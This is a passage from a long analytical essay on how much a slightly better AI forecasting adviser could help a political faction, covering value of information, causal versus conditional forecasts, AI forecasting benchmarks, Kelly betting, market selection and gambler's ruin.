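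But that formula leaves out that one forecast can make another redundant. If an accurate forecast for December will arrive in November, a forecast for December made in March adds little except more time to prepare. Millner and Heyen include this effect and find that short-range accuracy is often worth more than long-range accuracy, even when adjustment is costly and the distant future is very uncertain.

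The substitution works only if the actor can revise its decisions. The AEA article gives farmers as a counterexample, because they choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later if the rain fails. A faction that agrees to a fixed electoral pact, or openly backs a losing candidate for president, is in a similar position. When change is extremely difficult, the model's actor stays where it is and no forecast of any range helps it. The outcome then depends on the first choice, which the model takes as given.

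The model also leaves out rivals' reactions. B might notice A's new organizers and send its own, which could change how many A needs, though a fresh forecast each month would help A respond.

### What short-range skill can do

In the invented example at the start of this section, suppose the question resolves two years from now. If both factions must commit today, A is right 54.0% of the time and B 50.2%. If they can wait until six months before the outcome, A is right 76.6% of the time and B 63.1%, so A's edge more than triples. If they can wait until the last month, both do better still, but A's edge shrinks to 5 points.

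So when plans are easy to change, both factions can adjust instead of predicting, and in the last months this helps the worse forecaster more. A gains most where preparation takes several months, as it might for recruiting candidates or building support for a bill. The relevant horizon runs from the last chance to change course to the outcome, and it may be much shorter than the time since the plan began.

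Much long-range work may consist of such steps. One reader of Barak and Edelman reported the view that almost all long tasks give rich feedback along the way to anyone who knows what to look for. If that is right, the essay's conclusion is less reassuring than it appears, because an adviser with no talent for ten-year plans could still help a faction toward a ten-year goal. Another reader remarked that being one step ahead of an adversary is often enough to win.

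Some plans require looking far ahead. Suppose that A could leave the government now, lose its ministries, and return much stronger after an election in eighteen months. Every forecast for the next month would correctly show that leaving makes A worse off, so an adviser that judged each month separately would never recommend it. Barak calls a strategy purely long-term when no combination of short-term measures can explain it, and he and Edelman think that the real world is too unpredictable for elaborate strategies of this kind to succeed often. They may be right about elaborate strategies, but leaving a coalition is a simple one that parties do use.

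A must also revise its forecasts well for the substitution to work. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study, *EvolveCast*, in which language models responded to new evidence inconsistently and too cautiously. An adviser with that fault could start with the better forecast but lose its edge by the time A has to act.

Forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead, but this doesn't protect a country from lasting mistakes either. Nobody can forecast well how a new constitution will work in thirty years, but the assembly may be voting next week on whether to adopt it. A's adviser could still predict that vote slightly better than B's, although by then B can also count likely votes.

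## When a better forecast leads to a better decision

A forecast helps an actor only if it can change what the actor does. Economists call this benefit the value of information, which is how much better the actor does on average by choosing after seeing the forecast instead of before. For example, Factions A and B might both prepare for an election whenever they think the coalition partner is more than 50% likely to leave. If A correctly estimates the chance at 70% and B estimates it at 60%, both prepare, and A gains nothing from its better forecast.

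Suppose A must decide whether to force a vote in the assembly. It gains 1 if the vote succeeds, loses 1 if it fails, and gains nothing if it holds back, so forcing the vote is the better choice when the chance of success is above 50%. Without the adviser, A puts the chance at 50% every time and expects to gain nothing either way. The adviser gives calibrated forecasts of 64% on half of the occasions and 36% on the other half. At 64%, A forces the vote and gains 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 on average. At 36%, A holds back and gets 0. The forecasts therefore raise A's average gain from 0 to 0.14 per decision.

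Now suppose that a successful vote gains 3 and a failed one loses 7, perhaps because failure would discredit A's leader. If success gains $G$ and failure loses $L$, acting pays when the chance of success is above

$$\frac{L}{G + L},$$

which here is 70%. A would have held back without an adviser, and it still holds back at 64%. The same forecasts are now worth nothing. They are also worth nothing if success gains 7 and failure loses 3, because the threshold is then 30% and A goes ahead whatever the adviser tells it.

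The table shows how quickly the value falls as the threshold moves away from 50%. The gain and the loss add up to 2 in every row.

| Threshold | Gain if it succeeds | Loss if it fails | Value of 64%/36% forecasts | Value of 54%/46% forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

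If thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, the average value is about 0.02 for the first adviser and 0.0016 for the second. These averages equal the advisers' leads in Brier score over someone who always answers 50%. A lead in Brier score therefore overstates a forecast's value to an actor whose thresholds are mostly far from 50%, and understates it for one whose thresholds are mostly near 50%.

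### Predicting an event and predicting the effect of an action

The 64% in that example is the chance that a vote succeeds if A forces it. Forecasting tournaments mostly ask about events that the forecaster has no part in. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, distinguish three questions, which a government wondering whether to offer its coalition partner another ministry might put like this:

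- **What will happen?** The plain forecast, $P(Y)$, is the chance that the partner stays.
- **What will happen if X occurs?** The conditional forecast, $P(Y \mid X)$, is the chance that the partner stays in cases where the government makes the offer.
- **What would X cause?** The causal forecast, $P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(X))$, is the chance that the partner stays if the government makes the offer regardless of what would normally have prompted it.

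A plain forecast is enough for an actor that only has to adapt. If A's preparations for an election won't affect whether the partner leaves, A just needs to know how likely the partner is to leave. But most political choices are attempts to change what happens, so they require a causal forecast. A conditional forecast can point in the opposite direction from a causal one.

In a hypothetical record of 200 such cases, half of the partners were restless and half were content, and governments made most of their offers to the restless ones.

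| Partner | Stayed after an offer | Stayed without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Restless | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Content | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Offers made partners more likely to stay, whether or not they were restless, but partners who received one still stayed less often than those who didn't, because governments make offers when they are already in trouble. An adviser who forecast a 58% chance of a partner staying with an offer and a 70% chance without one would be perfectly calibrated, but a leader who thought the offer caused the difference would withhold it. If restlessness is the only relevant difference between the cases, making the offer to everyone would keep 70% of partners, compared with 55% if nobody received one.

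The decision threshold then applies to how much the offer raises the chance that a partner stays. Suppose keeping a partner is worth 10 and giving up a ministry means losing 1.5. The offer is worth making to restless partners, because raising their chance of staying by 20 points is worth 2, but not to content ones, because a 10-point rise is worth only 1.

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives an example from a real system in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. The author asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of advanced AI by the end of 2026. The answers were 62% with the law and 8% without it. Claude had put the chance of such a law at 1.5%, reasoning that only a great shock could bring it about and that the same shock would lead to the damage. The gap between the answers is therefore not evidence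 that a pause would be disastrous.

### How well AI systems handle conditions and causes

Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones and didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement. They thought current systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether they were better than the average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should measure this better. Until then, this second-hand report about older systems is a reason not to assume that A's adviser is as good at conditional questions as at plain ones.

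Causal forecasts are harder to test, because nobody can rerun an election with one thing changed. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on the Civilization series. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing, let the game continue and scored forecasts against the result. In one pilot they made a civilization a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change, with average gains in score of 0.013 to 0.062.

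A further check, on Claude Opus 4.5, gives less reason for confidence. Its Brier score was 0.165 with an empty condition added to the questions and 0.169 without it. With the real switch to a republic as the condition, the score worsened to 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was responding to the condition's content and not merely its phrasing. That seems right, but a model can respond to a condition and still predict its effect badly. The researchers describe the pilots as demonstrations and warn that skill against the game's rule-based opponents may not carry over to opponents who adapt, as B would.

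*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) offers another test, in which four models were asked about the effects of 40 real policies. The questions came from prominent studies that were probably in the models' training data, so the test, like a backtest, partly measures memory. The models were right 79.6% of the time overall. On the harder questions, which required choosing between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 94.3% on these questions, while GPT-4.1 scored only 51.7%. One of the worst results, 39%, was on the well-known finding that fining parents for picking up their children late from daycare made them late more often.

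The most worrying result for a political adviser is that accuracy on the harder questions fell from 72% to 34% when the prompt included an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. If A's staff tell the adviser what everyone in the party already believes, the adviser may repeat it as a forecast.

FutureSearch's remedy is to ask for causal forecasts only when one specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. A grant to a charity usually fits. A party leader's choice of candidate might fit too, but a coalition's joint decision doesn't, and neither does an offer that A can withdraw next week. Flexibility therefore lets an actor avoid long-range forecasting but makes the effect of each choice harder to define. FutureSearch says the method works well, based on practical experience and on reading the system's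 reasoning, but the track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster, not the causal method.

### Why decision makers ignore good forecasts

Often nobody has asked the question a decision depends on. In a bidding war for the media company Warner, people could bet on prediction markets on which buyer would win, but as the financial columnist Matt Levine pointed out, a large shareholder such as BlackRock cares more about how the deal would affect its investments. BlackRock's chief investment strategist, Wei Li, has called point forecasts over strategic horizons "basically pointless" and said the firm was turning to scenarios.

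Even a forecast on the right subject may not help with the decision. De Neufville argues that a single probability is hard to act on, because decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. Downing Street created a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. According to Michael Story, who worked there, Dominic Cummings said during the pandemic that some of the most useful material he received explained how the situation worked instead of forecasting it. A minister who understands how a virus spreads can think of measures that no forecaster has been asked about.

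Leaders may also distrust a forecast they dislike. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI was, if enforced by checks on data centers, and got estimates of 1% and 2.2%. His own movement had committed money and effort to this cause. He decided that such systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted on Astral Codex Ten that this looked bad in an essay about other people's stubbornness. He may be right, but a leader could dismiss any unwelcome forecast in the same way.

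A leader can believe a forecast and still act against it for other reasons. Alexander doubts that adding an AI to the experts who oppose a bad policy will stop it, since governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports. In A's case, the leader might promote a loyal officer whom the adviser expects to fail, because a more capable one could become a rival.

How often forecasts change decisions is disputed. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a forecaster once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, says the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that his organization has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised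 senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. One public example is a grant program for better AI benchmarks, which the institute's forecasts partly inspired.

Confidentiality could hide successes as well as failures, so the lack of public evidence is inconclusive. The economist Eva Vivalt, who is more favorable to forecasting than the essay, still expects the vast majority of interested organizations to do nothing substantive with it. But if B's leader ignores good analysts, A could gain an advantage by acting on forecasts that are no better than B's.

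### Cheaper forecasts and better questions

Some of these obstacles come from cost. An AI system produced Alexander's forecast about respiratory infections in five minutes for $8. He says a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Officials could then ask about their exact options, supply confidential documents and get detailed explanations. They could also have AI generate many conditional forecasts to find the "crux" questions, whose answers would do most to change a decision.

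Cheap forecasts also help answer causal questions. In the coalition example, asking about restless and content partners separately shows the offer's effect. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, and forecasting every one at $8 each would cost about $8,000. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, but no studies show how well it works. The method can still mislead if the forecaster leaves out the factor that matters.

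FutureSearch's documentation, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, says that a condition does not affect the outcome if the forecasts with and without it are nearly identical. This rule could save A from fighting over things that make no difference. But in the coalition example, slightly different numbers would make the two overall percentages equal even though the offer still helped both kinds of partner.

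*World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable*, by someone who helps build FutureSearch's forecaster, applies this kind of analysis to a live policy dispute, using a causal graph to link the decisions. It is less clear whether AI can do such work reliably. A commenter on *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* doubts that language models can write conditional questions that capture an actor's real options, judge them accurately or get anyone to use the answers. The commenter expects more success in repetitive settings such as insurance. Some political events, such as parliamentary votes, are also fairly repetitive, but the end of a coalition usually isn't.

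### Estimating how many decisions would change

Tiwari and colleagues caution that they measured an improvement in accuracy, not in the quality of decisions. Measuring decision quality requires looking at the decisions themselves. In the discussion of the forecasting essay, Vivalt suggests finding out what share of an organization's spending goes through the teams that use forecasts, and then how much the forecasts change that spending. An assessor can adapt this method to a faction.

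1. Take a random sample of the contested decisions that the actor is about to make. Past decisions are less suitable, since an AI adviser may remember how they turned out.
2. For each one, have the people responsible write down what they would do now, and what probability would change their minds, before they see the new forecast.
3. Find the share of decisions, $r$, that depend on a question the adviser can answer in time.
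4. Among those, find the share, $c$, in which the new forecast falls on the other side of the threshold from the old one.
5. Among those in turn, find the share, $u$, in which the actor follows the new forecast.

The share of decisions that change is $r \times c \times u$. Suppose that half of A's decisions depend on questions its adviser can answer ($r = 0.5$), and that A's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A forecast that moves from 50% to 64% or 36% then crosses the threshold 14% of the time ($c = 0.14$). If A's leader follows the forecast in half of those cases ($u = 0.5$), the share is 0.5 × 0.14 × 0.5 = 3.5%, or seven decisions in 200. In each of the seven, A switches from a choice with a 36% chance of proving right to one with a 64% chance, so it makes about two more right choices in total. If every right choice were a win, A's success rate would rise from 50% to 51%.

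By the same calculation, the low case of 54% requires one decision in seven to change. With evenly spread thresholds, this adviser would change slightly fewer than that, even if every decision depended on a question it could answer and A always followed its advice. The high case of 64% requires half of all decisions to change, which is possible only if nearly every threshold is close to 50%. Real thresholds may well cluster there, because people seldom fight over lopsided choices. The assessor should therefore measure the thresholds instead of assuming they are evenly spread.

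Counting changed decisions is much easier than counting extra wins. If seven decisions in 200 change, the true share of decisions that change probably lies between about 1.4% and 7%. Detecting a one-point rise in the success rate would take about 40,000 decisions with the adviser and as many without. The assessor should also weight each decision by its stakes, since one changed vote on the constitution may matter more than six changed appointments. The count will still leave out any option that A would never have considered without its adviser.

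## How small edges grow over repeated decisions

An adviser who changes seven of faction A's decisions in 200 may raise its success rate only from 50% to 51%. Even so small an edge could matter over many decisions. A's extra wins might simply add up, or each win might give A more money, votes or allies to use in the next contest, so that its gains compound.

### Wins that only add up

If A wins each of $n$ independent decisions with probability $p$, it can expect to finish $n(2p-1)$ wins ahead of B. Luck typically moves that lead by about

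$$2\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

wins in either direction. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the effect of luck grows only with its square root. At 54%, A can expect to be 2 wins ahead after 25 decisions, but luck typically moves the result by 5. After 1,001 decisions the expected lead is 80, and luck typically moves it by 32.

| Decisions | A wins most, at 51% | At 54% (low case) | At 64% (high case) |
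|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54% | 66% | 93% |
| 101 | 58% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To be 95% sure of winning more than it loses, A needs a little over 30 decisions in the high case, about 420 in the low case, and about 6,800 at a 51% success rate.

A side that wins most of the decisions may still gain little over its rival. A's share of the wins stays near 54% however long the series runs, so after 1,001 decisions A has won about 541 and B about 460. If every win is worth the same, and A can't use what it gains from one win to help it win another, A ends up with about 17% more than B.

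### Gains that A can stake again

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast resources can grow when each gain becomes part of the next stake. His gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. Noise on the wire makes some of these results wrong. Like A, the gambler has better information than his opponent but can't be certain of any one outcome.

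A gambler with an edge who stakes everything on every bet maximizes his average winnings, but his first loss leaves him with nothing. If many gamblers each made 25 even-money bets this way, with a 54% chance of winning each one, their average money would grow nearly sevenfold, but only about one in five million would have any left.

Suppose that he instead stakes a fraction $f$ of his money each time, at even odds. A win multiplies his money by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. One win and one loss leave him slightly worse off than before. With a stake of 8%, for example, 100 becomes 108 and then 99.36. Over a long series he wins a share $p$ of his bets, so the logarithm of his money grows on average by

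$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. This is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when

$$\frac{p}{1+f} = \frac{1-p}{1-f}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 2p-1.$$

Staking this fraction is called Kelly betting. Putting it back into the formula gives the highest possible growth rate,

$$g = \ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Success rate | Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double | Typical result of 100 bets, starting with 100 |
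|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.02% | about 3,470 | 102 |
| 54% | 8% | 0.32% | 216 | 138 |
| 64% | 28% | 3.97% | 17 | about 5,300 |

Whether compounding is alarming depends heavily on the size of the edge, because the growth rate for a small edge is close to half the square of the Kelly stake. The high-case stake is 3.5 times the low-case stake, so resources grow about twelve times as fast. If A and B fight 25 important contests a year, A's resources would double in about eight months in the high case, nearly nine years in the low case, and well over a century if A had a 51% chance of winning each contest.

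A may also grow less than is typical. After 100 low-case bets at the Kelly stake, it has about a 38% chance of being no better off than when it began. The economist Paul Samuelson made this kind of objection to Kelly betting for decades, and Ziemba (2016) concedes it in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. He describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 independent bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake, which at even odds means winning 57% of the time. Starting with 1,000, the Kelly bettor typically finished with about 17,000, and in 166 runs finished with more than 100,000. But 130 runs produced no gain, and the worst ended with 18.

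Kelly betting is also a poor guide for an actor that needs a certain amount by a certain date. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives the extreme example of someone who must turn 1 into 1,024 in ten even bets. The only way is to stake everything on every bet, which succeeds about 0.2% of the time in the low case and 1.2% in the high case. A faction that expects to lose power permanently at the next election might likewise take risks that would be foolish over the long run.

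### Why the growth rate is a difference in log scores

At even odds, staking 8% of one's money has the same result as betting all of it, with 54% on one side and 46% on the other. The winning part doubles, so 100 becomes either 108 or 92. Kelly betting thus amounts to dividing one's money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Kelly noted that if the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler can ignore the posted odds when dividing the money.

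After each bet, the bettor's money has been multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{probability the bettor gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the odds implied}}.$$

Even odds imply a 50% probability, so the multiplier in the low case is 0.54/0.50 = 1.08 after a win and 0.46/0.50 = 0.92 after a loss. The logarithm of this ratio is the bettor's log score minus the log score of the odds. The growth rate is the average of this difference, here −0.6899 − (−0.6931) = 0.0032.

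A bettor whose probabilities are wrong can still profit if they are less wrong than the odds. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) expresses the bettor's growth rate as the error in the odds minus the error in the bettor's beliefs. Each error is the average loss in log score compared with someone who knows the true probabilities.

The scores in Metaculus's FutureEval tournament measure the same growth rate multiplied by 100, with the professionals' forecasts in place of the odds. In the coalition example, A's forecast of 70% gave it a lead of 2.2 points over B's 60%. If B repeatedly offered A bets on such questions at the odds B's forecasts implied, which it has no reason to do, A's money would grow by about 2.2% per bet and double in about 32 bets.

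A bookmaker's cut hurts bettors with small edges the most. Suppose the bookmaker prices each side of an even match as if it had a 52.65% chance of winning, for a total of 105.3%. A bettor who wins 64% of the time now needs 26 bets to double their money instead of 17. One who wins 54% needs about 1,900 instead of 216, and one who wins 51% should not bet at all. In political contests, A similarly spends money and calls in favors whether it wins or loses.

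Grady and colleagues tested whether language models could grow their money by betting on their forecasts, against odds with a margin of about 5.3%. The models bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using match records, player statistics and real odds. Every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit. The rules required at least one bet on each matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so a model with no edge could have kept nearly all its money by betting tiny amounts. Newer models may do better, but an adviser who forecasts well may still be bad at judging how much to risk.

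### Stakes that are too large

For a small edge, the growth rate from staking a fraction $f$ is approximately

$$g(f) \approx (2p-1)f - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2.$$

The first term is the average gain, and the second is the amount by which swings in A's resources reduce growth. Doubling the stake doubles the first term but quadruples the second. At about twice the Kelly stake the two cancel out, and beyond that A's resources shrink over time, even though A wins more bets than it loses.

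| Stake | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Half the Kelly stake | 4%: doubles in 289 bets | 14%: doubles in 23 bets |
| The Kelly stake | 8%: doubles in 216 | 28%: doubles in 17 |
| One and a half times | 12%: doubles in 290 | 42%: doubles in 24 |
| Twice | 16%: barely shrinks | 56%: halves in 63 |
| Three times | 24%: halves in 69 | 84%: halves in about 3 |

An actor that overestimates its edge can easily stake too much. A faction with a true success rate of 54% has about a one-in-four chance of winning 58 or more of its first hundred decisions. If it wins exactly 58 and takes that as its true rate, it will stake 16% from then on, which is twice the ideal amount, and its advantage will produce no growth. A faction that doubts its edge and stakes half the ideal amount still gets three-quarters of the maximum growth.

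Thorp thinks investors who expect unusually high returns are more likely to overestimate than underestimate them. People who search past data for a winning system may find one that worked by luck, and a system that does work attracts competitors who reduce its returns. He therefore favors staking less than the Kelly formula suggests. By his approximation, betting half the Kelly stake also lowers the chance of ever falling to half one's starting money from 1/2 to 1/8.

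Thorp followed his own advice when he tested a sports betting system in 1994. He put up $50,000 and used deliberately cautious estimates of his edge, which was typically about 6%. He and a partner placed five to fifteen bets on a typical day and made $123,000 in 101 days of betting. Luck probably helped, since the model's expected profit was about $89,000. But the test shows that a modest edge can compound quickly when there are many bets, results arrive within days and winnings can go straight into the next bet.

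*Long-term capital growth* (Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba, 2024) identifies the size of the recommended bets as the main disadvantage of the Kelly method. In the high case, A would have to risk 28% of everything it has on each decision. Few party leaders would do that every two weeks, so A would probably stake less and grow more slowly than the formula allows.

### When accurate traders come to own the market

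Thorp's calculations assume an opponent with unlimited money. Between two factions with limited resources, A's gains have to come from B.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) analyzes this kind of closed market. In its main example, traders buy claims that pay 1 if a given event happens and claims that pay 1 if it doesn't. Each trader spends the same share of their wealth in every period and divides the rest between the claims in proportion to their own probabilities. The price of a claim is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If A and B are equally rich, and A puts the event at 70% and B at 60%, the claim that pays if it happens costs 0.65.

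A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 70/60 when the event happens and by 30/40 when it doesn't. If the true chance is 70% every time, A typically owns 90% of their combined wealth after about 100 questions and 99% after about 210. An observer who started with equal confidence in the two forecasters and updated that confidence by Bayes's rule after each outcome would reach the same percentages. In the long run, a trader with correct beliefs owns nearly everything if everyone else's beliefs are wrong.

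If B always says 50%, A's share typically rises from half to two-thirds after 216 questions in the low case and 17 in the high case. A two-thirds majority let A rewrite the constitution in the 100-seat assembly, but legislatures don't allocate seats in proportion to the accuracy of parties' forecasts.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove a more general result for complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. Under their conditions, only traders' beliefs and patience determine who survives. If traders are equally patient, those who update by Bayes's rule from initial beliefs that don't exclude the truth have an advantage. Among these traders, those who started with fewer possibilities do better because they learn faster.

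The result can fail in several ways that matter for politics. One is that A may be less patient than B. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

$$s = \ln\beta - D,$$

where $\beta$ is the trader's patience, which in their example equals the share of wealth saved in each period, and $D$ is the average error in the trader's beliefs, measured in log score. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything. Suppose that A's beliefs are exactly right but it spends 3% of its wealth each period, while B spends 0.5% and makes errors that cost 0.0216. A's index is −0.0305 and B's is −0.0266, so B ends up with all the wealth. In the low case, A would lose its whole advantage by spending only about a third of a percentage point more than B each period. A faction could easily do that by rewarding its supporters too generously.

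Incomplete markets can also favor a trader with less accurate beliefs. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. Politics resembles an incomplete market, since nobody can buy a claim that pays out if a general disobeys. If B wrongly believed that victory was near, it might recruit harder and save more than A, and so outgrow A even though A forecasts better.

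The conclusions may also fail when the economy's total wealth grows too quickly. If two traders are equally patient and equally wrong in different directions, neither disappears for good. Each holds nearly all the wealth at some times and almost none at others. A period in which one faction dominates is therefore weak evidence that its adviser is better.

### What politics may not supply

Kelly says his theory might apply to other economic situations, provided people can reinvest their profits and vary how much they stake. The full list of requirements is longer, and politics may not meet any of them.

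- Many bets: in the low case A needs hundreds of decisions of similar importance, while a government may face only a handful of major ones in a term.
- Divisible stakes: a faction can risk 8% of its campaign fund, but its leader can't risk 8% of the premiership in a confidence vote.
- Known odds: no bookmaker posts a price for forcing a vote, so A has to estimate both its chance of success and what it would gain or lose.
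- Gains that can be staked again: winning a budget vote may give A no extra votes for the next bill, and rivals may take back what it has won.
- Independent outcomes: if A relies on one mistaken belief in several decisions, it may lose them all together.
- Reserves that never run out: a bettor who always stakes a fraction of their money keeps something back, but a faction can lose its last seat.
- An opponent who accepts the bet: B can avoid a contest that it expects to lose, for example by withdrawing a bill before the vote.

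## Defeats that cannot be reversed

Ruin is a loss after which an actor can make no further decisions in the contest. For example, Faction A can win most of the time and still drop out of politics if a single defeat takes away its last seat or puts its leaders in prison.

### A gamble that pays only on average

Suppose a coin toss raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a toss. In *Ergodicity economics*, Collins starts a player with $100 and tosses the coin 100 times. The average result is about $13,150. But one head and one tail turn $100 into $90, so a player who gets 50 of each finishes with 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with, and about 1% finish above the average. The same toss can be a good bet at a smaller stake, since a player who risks only a quarter of their money each time typically sees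 it grow by about 0.6% a toss.

A process is non-ergodic when the average over many actors differs from what one actor experiences over time. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters argues that economists have neglected this difference and that attending to it resolves many of their puzzles. Peters and Murray Gell-Mann had earlier pointed out, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), that a decision-maker cannot average results across parallel selves. They proposed judging a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time.

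That is sensible advice for faction A, which will live through only one sequence of outcomes. But someone guarding against seizures of power in every country has to consider many factions. If a thousand factions took the coin gamble, most would shrink almost to nothing, but a few would become enormously strong. The average matters to this person because of those few.

Economists reply that their theory never told anyone to maximize average money. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) defend expected utility theory in their supplement to *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*. The theory averages how much each outcome is worth to the person choosing, and an extra dollar can be worth less to someone who already has many. If value rises with the logarithm of wealth, one toss changes it on average by

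$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.6 = -0.053,$$

so this person refuses even a single toss. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that the two approaches correspond, because maximizing growth over time is equivalent to maximizing the expected change in a suitable utility function. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) describes Peters's advice as growth-rate optimization, and Peters himself credits gamblers with knowing it as Kelly's criterion.

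The growth rule also leads to strange choices when ruin is possible. Losing everything makes the growth rate minus infinity, so a faction that followed the rule would choose to lose half its members for certain rather than take a gamble with a 99.9% chance of doubling them and a 0.1% chance of dissolution. Expected utility theory is more useful here because the faction can decide how bad dissolution would be. The arithmetic of the shrinking fortunes is the same under either theory.

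### How large a reserve a small edge needs

Nobody in the coin gamble ever reaches zero, because every loss is a percentage of what the player has. Political losses often come in whole units, such as a ministry or a regional party branch. Suppose that A and B own 50 branches between them, and the loser of each contest hands one to the winner until one side has none. This is the gambler's ruin problem, and Abraham De Moivre published its general solution in 1712, according to *The Several Dimensional Gambler's Ruin Problem* (2016).

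Let A win each round with probability $p$ and lose it with probability $q = 1 - p$. Write $w_i$ for the chance that A ends up with all $N$ units when it now has $i$. After the next round A has either one more unit or one fewer, so

$$w_i = p\,w_{i+1} + q\,w_{i-1}.$$

Since $p + q = 1$, this rearranges to

$$w_{i+1} - w_i = \frac{q}{p}\,(w_i - w_{i-1}).$$

Each additional unit therefore raises A's chance by $q/p$ times as much as the unit before it. In the low case this ratio is 0.46/0.54, or about 0.85, which makes the first few units the most valuable. A has no chance with no units and has already won with $N$, so the increases must add up to 1. Summing them gives

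$$w_i = \frac{1-(q/p)^i}{1-(q/p)^N}.$$

If neither side has an edge, all the increases are equal and the chance is simply $i/N$.

The average length of the contest follows from the same result. A's expected total gain is $Nw_i - i$ units, and A gains an average of $p - q$ units per round, so the contest lasts an average of $(Nw_i - i)/(p - q)$ rounds. The table applies both formulas to factions with equal reserves.

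| Units each | A wins everything, at 51% | At 54% (low case) | At 64% (high case) | Average rounds, low case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% | 64% | 1 |
| 5 | 55% | 69% | 95% | 24 |
| 10 | 60% | 83% | 99.7% | 83 |
| 25 | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% | 301 |

With enough in reserve, even the low-case edge makes final victory almost certain. It can also overcome a large disadvantage in resources. If A starts with 5 units against B's 45, it wins everything about 55% of the time in the low case, compared with 10% with no edge. This is some of the strongest arithmetic support for the view that small gains accumulate. But it takes about 280 rounds on average for one side to win everything, which is more than eleven years at 25 rounds a year.

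Most of the danger comes early, while A's reserve is small. *Gambler's ruin probability* (2012) gives the chance of ruin against an infinitely rich opponent as $(q/p)^i$. For a faction with 5 units in the low case, that is 45%, practically the same as against an opponent with 45 units. A's safety therefore depends much more on its own reserve than on B's. A needs 6 units in the high case, 19 in the low case and 75 at a success rate of 51% to have a 95% chance of never being ruined by an infinitely rich opponent, and if it has no edge, its ruin is certain.

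The weak point in this argument is that it assumes a fixed success rate. A faction with five branches usually has less money and fewer staff than one with 45, and it may lose contests for that reason however good its adviser is. If A wins 46% of rounds when it is the smaller side, 50% when the two are level and 54% when it is the larger, its chance of winning everything from 5 units falls from 55% to about 1%.

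### Why the weaker side wants one big contest

The worse forecaster, B, should want fewer, larger contests. In the low case, if both sides start with 25 units, B has a 2% chance of final victory when they stake one unit at a time and a 46% chance when they stake everything on one contest.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a general version of this. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* summarizes their theorem that "bold play" is the best way to reach a fixed goal when the odds are against the gambler. A gambler who has a fraction $f$ of the goal stakes all of it, or only the $1 - f$ still needed if that is less.

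Suppose B has fallen to a tenth of the total and still wins 46% of contests. Under a strategy called bold play, B stakes everything it has each time, or only as much as it needs to reach the total if that is less. Three straight wins would take it to four-fifths, where it would stake one-fifth and still have three-fifths if it lost. Bold play gives B a 7.3% chance of ending up with everything. If B's tenth were instead divided into 5 units, against 45 for its opponent, and B staked one unit at a time, its chance would be about one in 2,500.

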